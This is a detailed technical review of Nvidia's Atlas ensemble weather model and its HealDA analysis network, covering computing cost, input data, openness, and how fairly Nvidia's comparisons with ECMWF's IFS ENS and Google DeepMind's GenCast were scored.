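For a 15-day forecast, Atlas-SI takes about a third more computing than GenCast, and Atlas-EDM about a quarter more. Kossaifi and colleagues conclude that Atlas achieves its results "at a reduced computational cost compared to GenCast", which is true of a single step. An Atlas-SI step takes a third less time than a GenCast step, but covers half as long a period.

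Atlas-CRPS takes about 1/21 of GenCast's computing time, but it is less accurate for the first two days. The version of Atlas that is more accurate than GenCast for a week takes the most computing time of the four models. The paper therefore doesn't show that any one version of Atlas is both faster and more accurate than GenCast.

Atlas produces a map every six hours instead of every 12, so Atlas-SI takes less computing time per map. The extra maps are useful for tracking a fast-moving storm or catching the warmest part of the day, but they add little for a user who only needs to know next week's general pattern.

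#### Where the time goes

Atlas-CRPS takes 3.3 seconds to run the forecasting network and the decoder once each. All three versions use the same decoder, so it accounts for at most 4% of Atlas-SI's 94 seconds. Sampling takes nearly all of the rest.

If Nvidia timed the default setting, cutting the sampling steps from 60 to 30 would reduce the time for a 15-day member to about 48 minutes, well below GenCast's 70. The Atlas paper doesn't report how accuracy changes with the number of sampling steps. Xaurora, which also uses a stochastic interpolant, needs only ten, so Atlas may also need fewer, although Xaurora's developers trained it differently. Anyone with the Atlas model could easily test this, and the result could reverse the comparison of computing time with GenCast.

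Computing time also affects research. Nvidia's test used 28 start dates with 56 members each, or 1,568 members in all. By the same arithmetic, running them would take about 2,460 GPU-hours with Atlas-SI and 86 with Atlas-CRPS. A test with forecasts starting on every day of the year would take 13 times as long.

Nvidia's launch announcement gives no speed figure for Medium Range, though it does for other Earth-2 models. It describes the regional model CorrDiff as up to 500 times faster than traditional methods and FourCastNet 3 as up to 60 times faster than leading diffusion-based models. A figure of 1,000 on Nvidia's product page refers to energy savings with FourCastNet.

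### Where the starting data come from

Nvidia started its test forecasts from ERA5, which arrives too late for live forecasting. A live run needs a current analysis, such as those ECMWF and the US weather service make for their own models. Earth2Studio can download both.

Neither exactly matches the data used to train Atlas. ECMWF produces its current analyses with a newer version of its system than it used for ERA5, so they differ slightly from the training data. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning Atlas on these analyses as future work. Until then, live forecasts may be slightly less accurate than the published scores indicate.

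Atlas also needs precipitation as an input, but an analysis describes a single moment and precipitation is a total over several hours, so forecasting centres usually supply it from a short forecast. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Earth2Studio* records that Nvidia added total precipitation for the American global model's forecast data and noted that the analysis data did not support it. A user may therefore have to combine two sources to assemble Atlas's 75 inputs.

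### HealDA, an AI substitute for the analysis

Nvidia's HealDA is meant to remove the dependence on physics-based centres. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that turns a day of observations directly into an analysis. Unlike conventional data assimilation, it doesn't start from a short forecast.

HealDA takes in around ten million measurements from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations, covering the period from 21 hours before the analysis time to three hours after it. A separate small network processes the data from each type of instrument and places the results on a grid of 49,152 equal-area cells, each about 100 km across. A transformer with 330 million parameters then fills in the complete state of the atmosphere. Nvidia trained the model to reproduce ERA5 for 2000 to 2021 and tested it on 2022.

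HealDA produces an analysis in less than a second on an H100. Gupta and colleagues compare this with the set of analyses behind ECMWF's ensemble, which takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 computing nodes. Most of HealDA's running time is spent downloading observations, and NVIDIA cut the download time from 49 seconds to 38 in June 2026. An Atlas-SI forecast takes much longer, so the analysis adds little to the total time.

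#### How much accuracy HealDA loses

Gupta and colleagues ran three existing forecasting models from HealDA's analyses and from ERA5, without retraining them. Forecasts that started from HealDA were less accurate, and they measured this loss in hours of lead time. For example, the loss is 12 hours if a three-day forecast from HealDA is only as good as a three-and-a-half-day forecast from ERA5. The loss was about 12 hours for Aurora, up to 12 to 18 hours for FourCastNet 3, and 18 to 24 hours for FengWu, a Chinese single-forecast model.

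The size of the loss makes sense given how errors grow. If δ₀ is the error in the analysis, the error after time t is roughly

δₜ ≈ δ₀e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. Forecast errors double about once a day, so starting with twice the error costs about a day. HealDA's typical error in Z500 is around 50 m²/s², compared with about 25 for ECMWF's operational analysis, when both are measured against ERA5. For winds and temperatures higher up, its error is 50 to 100% larger than ECMWF's, and near the ground the two are much closer. After the first day, errors grew at about the same rate from either starting point, so the forecasting models seem to cope well with HealDA's unfamiliar analyses.

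Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with about a decade of traditional model development, so even a loss of less than a day matters. They trace most of the problem to overfitting at large scales. Twenty years of data contain only about 7,300 days, and a large network can memorise much of what distinguishes one day's global pattern from another's.

#### What it would take to run HealDA live

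HealDA depends heavily on satellites. In NVIDIA's *HealDA Global Data Assimilation*, a worked example for 1 January 2024, the average error in Z500 was 51 m²/s² with all 12.9 million observations, 165 with satellite observations alone, and 571 with only conventional observations, from sources such as balloons and ground stations. The example covers a single date, and the network was trained with both kinds present, so these errors show how much it relies on each kind, not how valuable the observations are in general.

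Both the example and HealDA's training use an archive from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. According to Nvidia's model card, NOAA's assimilation software had already thinned the observations in this archive. A live service would need a stream of similarly prepared data within hours. Nvidia has since added a real-time source of conventional observations to Earth2Studio, but HealDA would also need satellite data.

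### Has anyone tested HealDA with Atlas?

At launch, Nvidia said that HealDA and Medium Range together give the most skillful forecasts of any open pipeline made entirely of AI. Outsiders couldn't check this at the time because Nvidia didn't release HealDA's weights until 16 March 2026. Gupta and colleagues report a test of the pair, using the stochastic-interpolant version of Atlas. The scores below are CRPS for 2022, measured against ERA5 on a grid of about one degree, and lower is better.

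| System | Z500, day 1 | Z500, day 5 | Temperature at 850 hPa, day 1 | Temperature at 850 hPa, day 5 | Temperature at 2 m, day 1 | Temperature at 2 m, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealDA with Atlas | 35.7 | 131 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 36.4 | 138 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| IFS ENS | 23.9 | 115 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Atlas predicts the large-scale flow 5% better than FourCastNet 3 at day five from the same analyses, but FourCastNet 3 predicts 2 m temperature better on both days. Which Nvidia model forecasts best with HealDA therefore depends on the variable. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble beats HealDA with Atlas on all six scores. FourCastNet 3 can produce a ten-day ensemble member in under a minute on an H100.

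Comparisons with other developers' systems are harder to interpret. Three earlier AI pipelines, Aardvark Weather, FuXi Weather and XiChen, had typical Z500 errors of 390 to 490 m²/s² at day five, compared with 308 for HealDA and Atlas. But the three earlier pipelines make single forecasts, while the Atlas figure is for an ensemble average, which normally has a lower error. The tests also covered different years and grids, and Gupta and colleagues read the other systems' scores off published graphs.

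Huracan is a closer rival because it also produces ensembles. Its reported scores are better than those of HealDA with Atlas on all six measures when each system's forecasts are compared with an analysis instead of ERA5. At day five, for example, its score for temperature at 850 hPa is 0.73, compared with 0.78 for HealDA with Atlas. Gupta and colleagues object that Huracan's developers scored it against its own analysis, which is smoother than ERA5, and that this can make a forecast look up to a day better than it is. The objection is serious, but it doesn't show which system would score better in a fair test. Nvidia's claim is plausible, especially if "open" excludes Huracan, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

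#### A coarse analysis for a model that needs detail

HealDA's analysis has a resolution of about one degree, but Atlas's decoder requires a quarter-degree state, so Nvidia interpolates the analysis onto the finer grid. Interpolation can't add the missing detail, so the decoder starts from a blurred version of the present weather.

Starting from one-degree data probably has little effect on the large-scale forecast, because Atlas's forecasting network only works at one degree. Gupta and colleagues found that most models lost no more than three hours of lead time when they started from one-degree data instead of quarter-degree data. However, the decoder normally takes much of the fine detail from the present state, and without that detail it has only the terrain, the coastlines and the coarse change to work from. It may add detail over several steps, but the published scores can't show whether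 it does, because Gupta and colleagues calculated them on the coarse grid.

The two models' variables don't quite match either. HealDA produces 74 variables, including sea ice, which Atlas doesn't use. It doesn't produce surface pressure or precipitation, which Atlas requires. Surface pressure is fairly easy to estimate from sea-level pressure and terrain height. Precipitation is harder, and neither model card has instructions for getting it. Atlas also needs two starting states six hours apart, so a user has to run HealDA twice.

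### What is open

Nvidia has published Atlas's trained weights and Earth2Studio, the code for running it. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the NVIDIA Open Model License, and Nvidia describes them as ready for commercial and non-commercial use. Earth2Studio has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. Nvidia has since moved at least one other weather model to a Linux Foundation licence, according to its *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026).

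Atlas-CRPS seems to have been released after Atlas-SI, as NVIDIA added it to the model card between March and September 2026. It cut the computing time for a 56-member ensemble on one processor from days to hours.

The main thing missing is code for training Atlas. Nvidia directs users to PhysicsNeMo, its package for training physics-related AI, for recipes for its Earth-2 models. These include a recipe for HealDA, which Nvidia marks as under construction, but there doesn't appear to be one for Atlas. Researchers could write their own using the Atlas paper, which gives the network's dimensions and most of the training schedule, and the ERA5 data is public. Kossaifi and colleagues describe Atlas as "fully open", which is more accurate for running the model than for rebuilding it.

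The model card lists only Nvidia processors from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and the newer Hopper and Blackwell generations as supported. Atlas-SI's 4.2 billion parameters alone take up about 17 gigabytes of memory at four bytes each.

### Who uses it

Brightband, an American company that makes AI weather tools, was already using Medium Range to produce daily global forecasts when Nvidia launched the model. Its chief executive, Julian Green, said that Brightband was among the first to run the model operationally and that the open release helps others compare and improve it. Brightband belongs to Nvidia's programme for start-ups, so it isn't entirely independent.

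Brightband is the only organisation that Nvidia's launch announcement clearly identifies as using Atlas. The announcement names more than a dozen others that use or are testing Earth-2, but where it specifies a model, it is nearly always a different one. The Israel Meteorological Service runs CorrDiff, the energy company TotalEnergies is evaluating Nowcasting, and the insurer AXA uses FourCastNet to generate hypothetical hurricanes. The US National Weather Service was evaluating "the new models", which may include Medium Range.

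## Nvidia's test against the European physics-based ensemble

Nvidia compared Atlas's forecasts for 2020 with those of two other ensembles, ECMWF's physics-based IFS ENS and Google DeepMind's GenCast. All three versions of Atlas beat IFS ENS on most variables for the full 15 days. Their largest leads came at the start of the forecast, when the choice of starting data probably favoured Atlas.

### The test protocol

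Kossaifi and colleagues started forecasts at midnight UTC on 28 dates: the 2nd and 16th of every month, plus the 8th from January to April. For each date they ran 56 members out to 15 days and compared them with ERA5 every six hours, at every point of the quarter-degree grid. They weighted each point by the area it represents, so that the closely spaced points near the poles didn't count too heavily in the global average. They ran GenCast the same way, except that it produces a map only every 12 hours.

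Nvidia's 28 start dates are a small sample. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, starts forecasts at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, for a total of 732 start times. Nvidia's dates are at least six days apart, so they repeat each other less than daily forecasts would, and 28 are enough to reveal a large difference. But 12 of the 28 fall in the first four months, so the northern winter and early spring are overrepresented.

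Kossaifi and colleagues write that the baselines also had 56 members, but IFS ENS had 51. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the fair CRPS doesn't depend on the number of members and five extra members would lower the error of the ensemble average by only about 0.1%.

### Measuring the error and the spread

Besides the CRPS, Nvidia reports two other scores. The first is the root mean square error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean. If x̄ is the average of all the members at some point and y is what happened there,

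RMSE = √(average of (x̄ − y)²),

where the average covers all start dates and grid points. The ensemble mean is smoother than any real weather map, because the members disagree about where the storms are. A low RMSE therefore shows that the ensemble is centred in the right place, but not that its members look realistic or differ by the right amount.

The spread-skill ratio checks how much they differ. The spread is the square root of the average variance among the members, and for M members

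spread-skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE.

In a good ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so it should typically be as far from the mean as the members are, which gives a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 means the members are too close together and the forecast is overconfident. The square root at the front corrects for the ensemble mean being slightly noisy when there are few members.

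Suppose a three-member ensemble predicts temperatures of 14, 15 and 16 degrees for Monday, and 20, 21 and 22 for Tuesday. The variance is 1 on both days, so the spread is 1 degree. The actual temperatures are 18 and 20 degrees. A forecaster who trusted this ensemble would have given Monday's 18 degrees no chance. The ensemble mean was wrong by 3 degrees on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, so the RMSE is √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.2 degrees. The ratio is 1.15 × 1/2.2, or about 0.5.

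Two days are far too few to judge a real ensemble. Even a year's average can mislead, because too little spread among members in the tropics can cancel out too much spread elsewhere. Rasp and colleagues call the spread-skill ratio only a first-order test.

### IFS ENS in 2020 and since

In 2020, IFS ENS ran on an 18 km grid with 91 vertical levels (Lavers 2020, *Monitoring the ECMWF forecast system*). ECMWF created most of the differences between the members' starting states by repeating the data assimilation with small changes to the observations and the model, and it added further disturbances. During the forecast, ECMWF randomly varied the model's approximations of processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds.

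ECMWF installed a new version of its ensemble on 30 June 2020, partway through Nvidia's test year, so 16 of the 28 forecasts came from the old version and 12 from the new one. The upgrade improved forecasts mainly in the stratosphere and had only a small effect lower down, so it probably made little difference to the results.

Later upgrades matter more to anyone choosing between Atlas and IFS ENS today. *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* (Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues, 2021) describes the first upgrade in the table below, and ECMWF (2025) lists the change in levels. The 2023 figures come from *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell), the 2024 figures from *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), and the last row from ECMWF (2026).

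| Date of upgrade | Main change | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2021 | Levels increased from 91 to 137 | Better medium-range ensemble forecasts |
| 27 June 2023 | Grid refined from 18 km to 9 km | 2–6% on most surface scores, 1–3% on most scores higher up |
| 12 November 2024 | New way of varying the model between members, more use of temperature readings from weather stations | In the northern winter, CRPS for 10 m wind speed better by 12% at day 1 and 6% at day 10; for 2 m temperature, by 11% and 2% |
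| 12 May 2026 | Data assimilation that treats atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together, revised treatment of heavy showers | Better upper-air wind and temperature in the tropics |

ECMWF has therefore made some of its largest gains in surface wind, where Atlas also had its largest lead. If the 2023 and 2024 improvements simply combine, they lower surface wind error by roughly 8 to 17%, depending on the lead time. This estimate is generous because the 2024 figures are for the season and hemisphere that benefited most.

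Atlas would share part of the improvement. Some of it comes from better analyses, and a live Atlas forecast can start from those too.

### What Nvidia found

Kossaifi and colleagues express each result as the percentage by which Atlas's error is lower than that of IFS ENS. The clearest gains were in eastward and northward wind at 10 m. Atlas's CRPS for these was nearly 50% lower at the start of the forecast and stayed more than 10% lower throughout the first six days. (At hour zero itself, Atlas's state is identical to ERA5 and has no error at all, so the 50% presumably refers to the first forecast steps.)

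Atlas also kept a clear lead in temperature and humidity at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, and was still ahead on these and on surface wind at day 15. But its lead in Z500, the usual measure of large-scale flow, shrank until the two systems were nearly level after about day 12.

Some convergence is expected so close to the limit of predictability. Atlas's continued lead on the other variables is more surprising. One likely reason is that IFS ENS has small systematic errors that don't fade with lead time, such as winds that are consistently a little too strong or too weak in certain places. Atlas learned ERA5's averages during training, so it should have fewer such errors when forecasts are scored against ERA5. If so, part of its lead at day 15 comes from matching ERA5's typical weather rather than from predicting the weather on that particular day.

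In the Atlas paper's abstract, Kossaifi and colleagues mention statistically significant improvements in a sentence that covers both IFS ENS and GenCast, but the significance tests they describe compare Atlas only with GenCast. A lead of 10% or more sustained for days is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences late in the forecast warrant less confidence.

#### Overconfident, but still ahead

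The three versions differed more in spread than in their advantage over IFS ENS. The members of Atlas-SI, the most accurate version, were slightly too close together. Atlas-CRPS, the fast version trained directly on the CRPS, was more overconfident than the others. Kossaifi and colleagues think this is because the error term outweighs the spread term in its training, though overfitting is at least as likely a cause.

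It may seem odd that an overconfident ensemble can still have a much better CRPS than IFS ENS, since the CRPS is meant to penalise the wrong spread. A simple case shows how mild the penalty is. Suppose the forecast follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and its centre misses the outcome by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The average CRPS is then

(√(2(s² + σ²)) − s) / √π.

The score is lowest when s = σ. It is only about 1% worse if the spread is 20% too small, and 8% worse if the spread is half what it should be. A modest gain in accuracy more than offsets that.

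People who use the probabilities would notice the difference much more, so the spread-skill ratio matters as much to them as the CRPS. With a spread 20% too small, a range that should contain 90% of outcomes contains only 81%, so outcomes fall outside it nearly twice as often as the forecast implies. An electricity company that keeps enough backup power for all but the worst 10% of forecast cases would run short about 15% of the time.

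#### Uncertainty that the test leaves out

The spread of all three versions is probably less adequate in live use than in Nvidia's test. Kossaifi and colleagues don't describe varying Atlas's starting state as ECMWF does, so all 56 members appear to start from the same ERA5 state. This does no harm when the forecasts are also scored against ERA5, because the starting state is then correct by definition.

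In a live forecast, the analysis has errors, and every member started from it would inherit them. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they started Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 from a single HealDA analysis. For much of the forecast, FourCastNet 3's spread-skill ratio was well below that of IFS ENS, which they attribute to the missing uncertainty in the starting state. Users can address this by starting Atlas's members from different analyses, but Nvidia's scores don't show how well that works.

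### Atlas's home advantage

Atlas's forecasts started from ERA5, and Nvidia scored them against ERA5. IFS ENS started from ECMWF's operational analysis, a different estimate of the same weather. If Nvidia also scored IFS ENS against ERA5, its measured error was already above zero at the start of the forecast.

The two analyses differ because ECMWF makes them with different versions of its model. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a case study of a storm, gives the resolution as 9 km for the operational analysis and 31 km for ERA5. The operational analysis should therefore contain smaller and stronger features, even after both are put on a quarter-degree grid, and should be closer to the truth. It could include a real, narrow band of strong wind that is missing from ERA5. If IFS ENS forecast that band correctly, scoring the forecast against ERA5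 would count the band as an error.

Gupta and colleagues report that in 2022 the average 850 hPa temperature of the IFS ENS ensemble already differed from ERA5 by 0.71 degrees at the start of the forecast. A day later the difference was 0.77 degrees, so most of the apparent error in the one-day forecast was present before the forecast began.

#### Observations from the future

Atlas's starting data also contained information that no live forecast could have. ECMWF produces ERA5 in 12-hour blocks, from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. UTC and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and each state in a block uses observations from the whole block. Rasp and colleagues point out that the ERA5 state for midnight therefore reflects observations made up to nine hours later. The operational analysis for midnight uses observations made up to only three hours later.

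Nvidia started every forecast at midnight, and Atlas's first prediction was for 6 a.m. That prediction was easy for two reasons. Observations from 6 a.m. had already influenced the starting state. Also, ERA5 follows a run of ECMWF's own model within each block of observations, so an AI model that forecasts from midnight to 6 a.m. only has to imitate that model. From 6 a.m. to noon, it must also anticipate the corrections that come with the next block. Rasp and colleagues found that the errors of AI models zigzag every six hours as a result.

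Starting from ERA5, which includes observations made after the forecast's start time, gives a modest benefit that lasts beyond the first step. GraphCast's error was up to 5% lower when it started at midnight or noon than at 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., when ERA5 includes observations from only the next three hours. Gupta and colleagues estimate the gain for FourCastNet 3 at three to six hours of lead time. GenCast also started from ERA5, so this advantage affects only the comparison with IFS ENS.

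### Which standard did Nvidia use for IFS ENS?

The Atlas paper does not state which dataset Nvidia scored IFS ENS against. Its formulas have a single "ground truth", and ERA5 is the only dataset it mentions for scoring, so Nvidia probably scored IFS ENS against ERA5 as well. Atlas's lead of nearly 50% at the first steps is also what one would expect in that case.

Rasp and colleagues instead follow the usual practice of scoring AI models that start from ERA5 against ERA5, and ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis. They argue that using ERA5 for both would put ECMWF's forecasts at an unfair disadvantage. The difference between ECMWF's scores against the two references shrinks with lead time, although it persists for some variables, such as temperature at 2 m.

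Gupta and colleagues, who mostly work at Nvidia themselves, argue the opposite. They say the CRPS can rank forecasts only if all of them are scored against the same standard. A forecaster who predicted the long-term average every day, and was scored against that average, would get a perfect score of 0 for a useless forecast. To demonstrate the problem, they scored IFS ENS and two versions of FourCastNet 3 against ERA5, and then against HealDA's analysis, which is smoother. For humidity at 700 hPa, scoring the same forecasts against HealDA's analysis made all three models look better by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. For Z500 it made almost no difference.

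That result comes from an unusually smooth, AI-made analysis. ERA5 and the operational analysis are much more alike, so the result doesn't mean Atlas's lead is inflated by 12 to 24 hours. But it does show that the choice of analysis, which many readers would overlook, can matter more than the differences between good forecasting systems.

Scoring each system against its own analysis rewards both for matching that analysis, including its errors, while scoring both against ERA5 gives only Atlas this advantage. Weather stations and other direct observations would avoid the problem, though they cover the globe unevenly. Lang and colleagues describe how the problem affected ECMWF's evaluation of its 2023 upgrade. Forecasts of surface wind in the tropics seemed to get worse when compared with ECMWF's own analysis, because the analysis had begun to use many more satellite wind measurements and so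 shared less of the forecasts' error. The forecasts were no worse when compared with observations.

#### How much of the lead could this explain?

Gupta and colleagues scored the same 2022 IFS ENS forecasts against both ERA5 and the IFS ENS's own analysis, which gives a rough measure of the effect. The last column shows how far ahead a rival would appear to be if it scored as well against ERA5 as IFS ENS did against its own analysis.

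| Variable and lead time | CRPS of IFS ENS against its own analysis | CRPS of IFS ENS against ERA5 | Apparent lead of an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500, day 1 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 12% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, day 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 18% |
| Temperature at 2 m, day 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Z500, day 5 | 114 | 115 | 1% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, day 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 3% |
| Temperature at 2 m, day 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 10% |

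These scores are for a different year and a grid of about one degree. The effect could be larger on Nvidia's finer grid, because the two analyses differ most in their small details.

The table has no figures for surface wind, where Atlas's lead was largest. Wind at 10 m plausibly behaves like temperature at 2 m, because both depend heavily on how a model treats the ground. If it does, the choice of standard could account for more than half of the 50% lead at the start and much of the 10% lead at day six. Atlas's lead in Z500 after the first few days is much more certain, because by day five the choice of standard hardly affects it.

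### Reasons to think Atlas is really better

Atlas probably forecast better than the IFS ENS of 2020, even after a generous allowance for the starting data. It led on Z500 until about day 12, long after the mismatch between the two analyses had stopped mattering for that variable. The extra hours of observations in its starting data can explain only a small part of that lead.

Another AI model, GraphCast, has also beaten an ECMWF physics-based forecast in a fairer comparison. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) compares ECMWF's high-resolution forecast with a version of GraphCast that its developers had adapted to the operational analysis. Both forecasts started from that analysis and were scored against it, so neither had an advantage from its starting data. GraphCast did better on sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed at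 every lead time tested, from one to ten days. These were single forecasts rather than ensembles.

The best evidence about today's IFS comes from ECMWF, which reports in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that its AI system has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system on most variables, out to 15 days. The comparison includes the 2023 and 2024 upgrades, and because the forecasts run live, they can't start from ERA5. ECMWF develops both systems, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

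A good AI model is therefore more likely to beat the current IFS ENS by 5 to 15% than by Nvidia's 50%. Whether Atlas would achieve that smaller lead is unknown. When Atlas started from HealDA's less accurate analyses, IFS ENS beat it on all six published scores. The most informative comparison, which Nvidia's test doesn't include, would start Atlas from ECMWF's operational analysis, without any future observations, and score both ensembles against weather stations.

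## Nvidia's test against Google DeepMind's GenCast

GenCast is a tougher standard for Atlas than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It is also a fairer one, because Nvidia started both AI models from ERA5 and scored both against it. Atlas-SI's forecasts were better than GenCast's for about the first week, after which Nvidia found no difference between them. The other two versions of Atlas had no overall advantage over GenCast.

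### How GenCast works

Like Atlas-EDM, GenCast uses diffusion to turn random noise into a predicted change in the weather. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sampler with 20 noise levels, which takes 39 passes through the network for each forecast step.

In each pass, GenCast's encoder moves the data from the quarter-degree grid to a mesh of 41,162 points spaced almost evenly over the globe. A transformer then processes the mesh in 16 blocks, and in each block a point exchanges information with every point up to 32 links away. A decoder then returns the result to the grid. Google DeepMind (2024) highlighted GenCast's adaptation to the Earth's shape when it announced the model, and Atlas's forecasting network has no comparable adaptation.

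GenCast's mesh points are about 120 km apart, so it does much of its computation at nearly the same resolution as Atlas. Google DeepMind also trained it for two million steps on one-degree data and only 64,000 on quarter-degree data. The main difference is that GenCast's noise covers the quarter-degree grid, so two ensemble members can differ in fine detail even where their large-scale weather is the same. Atlas's decoder is deterministic, so it produces the same fine detail whenever the large-scale weather is the same.

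GenCast forecasts in 12-hour steps because ERA5 groups observations into 12-hour blocks. A six-hour step can stay within a block or cross into the next, and Price and colleagues point out that changes within a block vary less than changes from one block to another. A 12-hour step always ends in the next block, so the network has only one kind of change to learn. Atlas's six-hour steps alternate between the two kinds, and its forecasting network doesn't receive the time of day, so it must infer from the weather which kind comes next.

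| | GenCast | Atlas-SI |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 84 | 75 |
| Time step | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Main network works on | 41,162 mesh points | 10,920 patches of the one-degree grid |
| Numbers for each point or patch | 512 | 3,328 |
| Transformer blocks | 16 | 12 |
| Reach of attention in one block | About 3,800 km | The whole globe |
| Random noise added on | Quarter-degree grid | One-degree grid |
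| Training years | 1979–2018 | 1980–2019 |
| Training examples, counting repeats | 66 million | 9.6 million |

GenCast trained on its 40 years of data more than 1,100 times over, compared with about 164 for Atlas-SI, and still forecast well in a year it had not trained on. If Atlas-SI overfits, its size is probably as much a cause as the number of passes through the data.

### Why Nvidia chose GenCast

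Kossaifi and colleagues call GenCast the strongest publicly available ensemble model they know of that was trained on similar ERA5 data. Similar training data matters because a model also trained on ECMWF's operational analyses could outperform Atlas through better data rather than better design. They name ECMWF's AI ensemble and Google DeepMind's FGN as models to compare with Atlas once it has been fine-tuned on operational data.

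Using GencCast allows a clean test, but it was no longer Google DeepMind's best model. Alet and colleagues had used it as the baseline for FGN in June 2025, seven months before Atlas appeared. Google now publishes FGN's weights too, under the name WeatherNext 2. It recommends WeatherNext 2 for new projects and keeps GenCast available for research and benchmarking.

Atlas's training data included 2019, the year before the test period, while GenCast's stopped at 2018. On the other hand, GenCast's training weighted grid points by area, as the test scores do, and Atlas's did not. Neither difference is likely to have changed the result of Nvidia's test much.

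Both models also benefited because ERA5's midnight states include observations made after midnight. Price and colleagues found that GenCast consistently scored better when forecasts started at midnight and noon than at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and they used the less favourable times in their own test.

### How each version of Atlas did

Kossaifi and colleagues compared the models' CRPS and ensemble-mean error, using the same 28 start dates as in the comparison with IFS ENS.

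| Version | Better than GenCast | Worse than GenCast | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-SI | To about day 7 | – | After about day 7 |
| Atlas-EDM | – | Z500 | Other variables |
| Atlas-CRPS | Around days 8–10 | First two days | Most other lead times |

In their written discussion, Nvidia's researchers say which differences were significant, but not how large they were. They emphasise that Atlas-SI is ahead in the first week, when forecasts are most useful for making decisions. This is a fair point, since few people base plans on a forecast for day 13.

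The Atlas-EDM result is the most relevant to Nvidia's argument for simple designs. Atlas-EDM and GenCast both use diffusion and follow the same 2022 method by Tero Karras and colleagues, so comparing them comes closest to testing a large, plain transformer against a specialised mesh. The two performed about equally, except on Z500, where GenCast was better. This supports the claim that a general-purpose network is good enough, but not that it is better. Atlas outperformed GenCast only when Nvidia changed the method of generating forecasts.

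Even this comparison reflects more than the difference between networks, because GenCast's developers adjusted the diffusion method to suit weather. They matched the noise levels used in training to those used in forecasting, instead of drawing them from the log-normal distribution that Karras and colleagues suggested. They also made the noise uniform over the sphere instead of over the flat grid, which Price and colleagues say gave a small but consistent improvement. Kossaifi and colleagues describe neither change for Atlas-EDM, and adopting them might close the gap on Z500.

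#### Which variables the comparison covers

Kossaifi and colleagues single out six variables for evaluation: Z500, temperature and humidity at 850 hPa, total water vapour in the column of air, and the two components of wind at 10 m. These choices are sensible but leave out 2 m temperature, the number most people look for in a forecast.

GenCast doesn't predict total water vapour either. To include it, Nvidia would have had to add up GenCast's humidity over 13 pressure levels. That sum only approximates ERA5's figure, which would put GenCast at a slight disadvantage. Kossaifi and colleagues don't describe such a calculation. That leaves five of the six variables that both models predict directly.

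### Spread: one ensemble too narrow, the other too wide

Atlas-SI's ensemble members were slightly too close together, while GenCast's were often too far apart at longer lead times. Atlas-SI's lead doesn't depend on this difference, because it also had the lower error in the ensemble mean, which doesn't measure whether the spread is right.

Nvidia's result for GenCast is odd because Google DeepMind's researchers found almost the opposite. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) report that GenCast's spread-skill ratio in 2019 was usually just below 1, meaning the ensemble was very slightly too narrow. In their earlier preprint, they gave the ensemble members different starting states, then tested the model with identical ones. The CRPS hardly changed, but the ensemble became somewhat too narrow overall.

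Nvidia appears to have started every member from the same ERA5 state, which should have made GenCast's ensemble narrower, if anything. The two tests used different years, start times and numbers of dates, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the disagreement. Nvidia's results on 28 dates are weak evidence that GenCast is generally underconfident.

In live use, starting every ensemble member from the same imperfect analysis lowers the spread-skill ratio. This would partly correct an ensemble with too much spread but worsen one with too little, so Atlas-SI needs varied starting states more than GenCast does.

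### What the significance test can detect

Weather is much harder to predict on some dates than on others, so scores usually vary far more between dates than between two good models. A paired t-test accounts for this by comparing the models' scores on each date.

Suppose GenCast scores 100, 140, 90 and 120 on four dates, and Atlas scores 97, 136, 88 and 117. The differences are −3, −4, −2 and −3. The test calculates

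t = d̄ / (s / √T),

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and T is the number of dates. Here d̄ is −3 and s is about 0.82, so t is about −7.3. If the models were really equally good, a value that far from zero would turn up about once in 200 tests. Atlas's lead is significant even though it is tiny compared with the 50-point range between dates, because it is so consistent.

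Kossaifi and colleagues count a difference as significant if equally good models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With 28 dates, t has to be above 2.05 or below −2.05, so the average difference must be at least 0.39 standard deviations (2.05/√28). If Atlas's lead varied between dates with a standard deviation of three percentage points, its average lead in the sample would have to be at least 1.2% to be significant. A true lead of about 1.6% would have an 80% chance of being detected.

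#### After the first week

Kossaifi and colleagues say that 28 dates give "more than enough statistical power". This seems right for the first week, where they found significant differences. It is less convincing for the second week, where Atlas-SI and GenCast could be equally good or differ by too little to detect with 28 dates.

Both explanations are plausible. Good ensembles become more alike as they approach the limit of predictability. The difference between two models also tends to vary more from date to date, which makes a small average lead harder to detect. Testing on four times as many independent dates would halve the smallest detectable difference.

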